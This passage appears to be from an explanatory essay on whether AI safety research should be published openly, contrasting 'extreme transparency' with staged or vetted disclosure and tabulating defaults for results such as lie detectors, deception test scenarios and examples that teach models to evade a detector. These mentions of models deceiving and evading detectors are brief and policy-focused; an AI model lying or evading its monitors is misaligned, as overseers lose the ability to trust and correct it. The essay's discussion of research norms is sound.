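Navaie argues for "extreme transparency", in which researchers register their plans and release their data, code and failed tests from the start, except where they have documented a hazard. Navaie's reason is that alignment researchers often claim that something dangerous will not happen, which is hard to prove, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Outsiders need this material to look for what the original team missed.

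In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued for restraint in publishing. They asked whether publishing a result helps people who want to cause harm more than people who want to prevent it. That depends on whether attackers would have found the result anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a fix exists and can spread quickly. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can issue a patch. Many harmful uses of AI exploit people or institutions, which are much harder to fix, so Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying the norms of computer security.

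Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of open-weight models should measure how much risk these models add to what people can already do with other tools. Few studies of misuse had done so. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Lawrence Chan recommended publishing most interpretability research widely, but said that work that could make models much more powerful should first be shown to a small group of trusted people.

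The two sides disagree less than the phrase "extreme transparency" suggests. Navaie compares alignment researchers to drug companies, which publish trial plans and side effects but not how to manufacture the drug. The positions conflict when the material outsiders need to check a claim is also what an attacker needs to cause harm, as with the 200 examples.

| Result | Sensible default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
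| A detector misses lies in some models | Publish in full | Its users need to know, and attackers could find out by testing it |
| A proof about when a machine will accept being switched off | Publish in full | Others have to check every step, and misuse is hard to imagine |
| New scenarios for testing deception | Publish most and hold some back | Companies may train later models on the public ones |
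| Examples that teach models to evade a detector | Share with vetted researchers | They are ready to use, and nobody can recall the models |
| A training method that makes models both more honest and more capable | Show it to a small group first | The benefit to safety may not outweigh faster progress |

The last row is the most open to dispute, because researchers often can't predict which effect will be larger. A small group of trusted readers may also share the authors' assumptions and miss a problem that an outsider might notice, such as the method failing to make models more honest.

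There is little evidence on how well withholding research prevents harm. By the end of GPT-2's staged release in 2019, OpenAI had reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to justify it. A university group that withholds a result faces the same uncertainty, and its students also lose a publication they may need. They can recover some credit by publishing a paper that describes the finding without the dangerous part.
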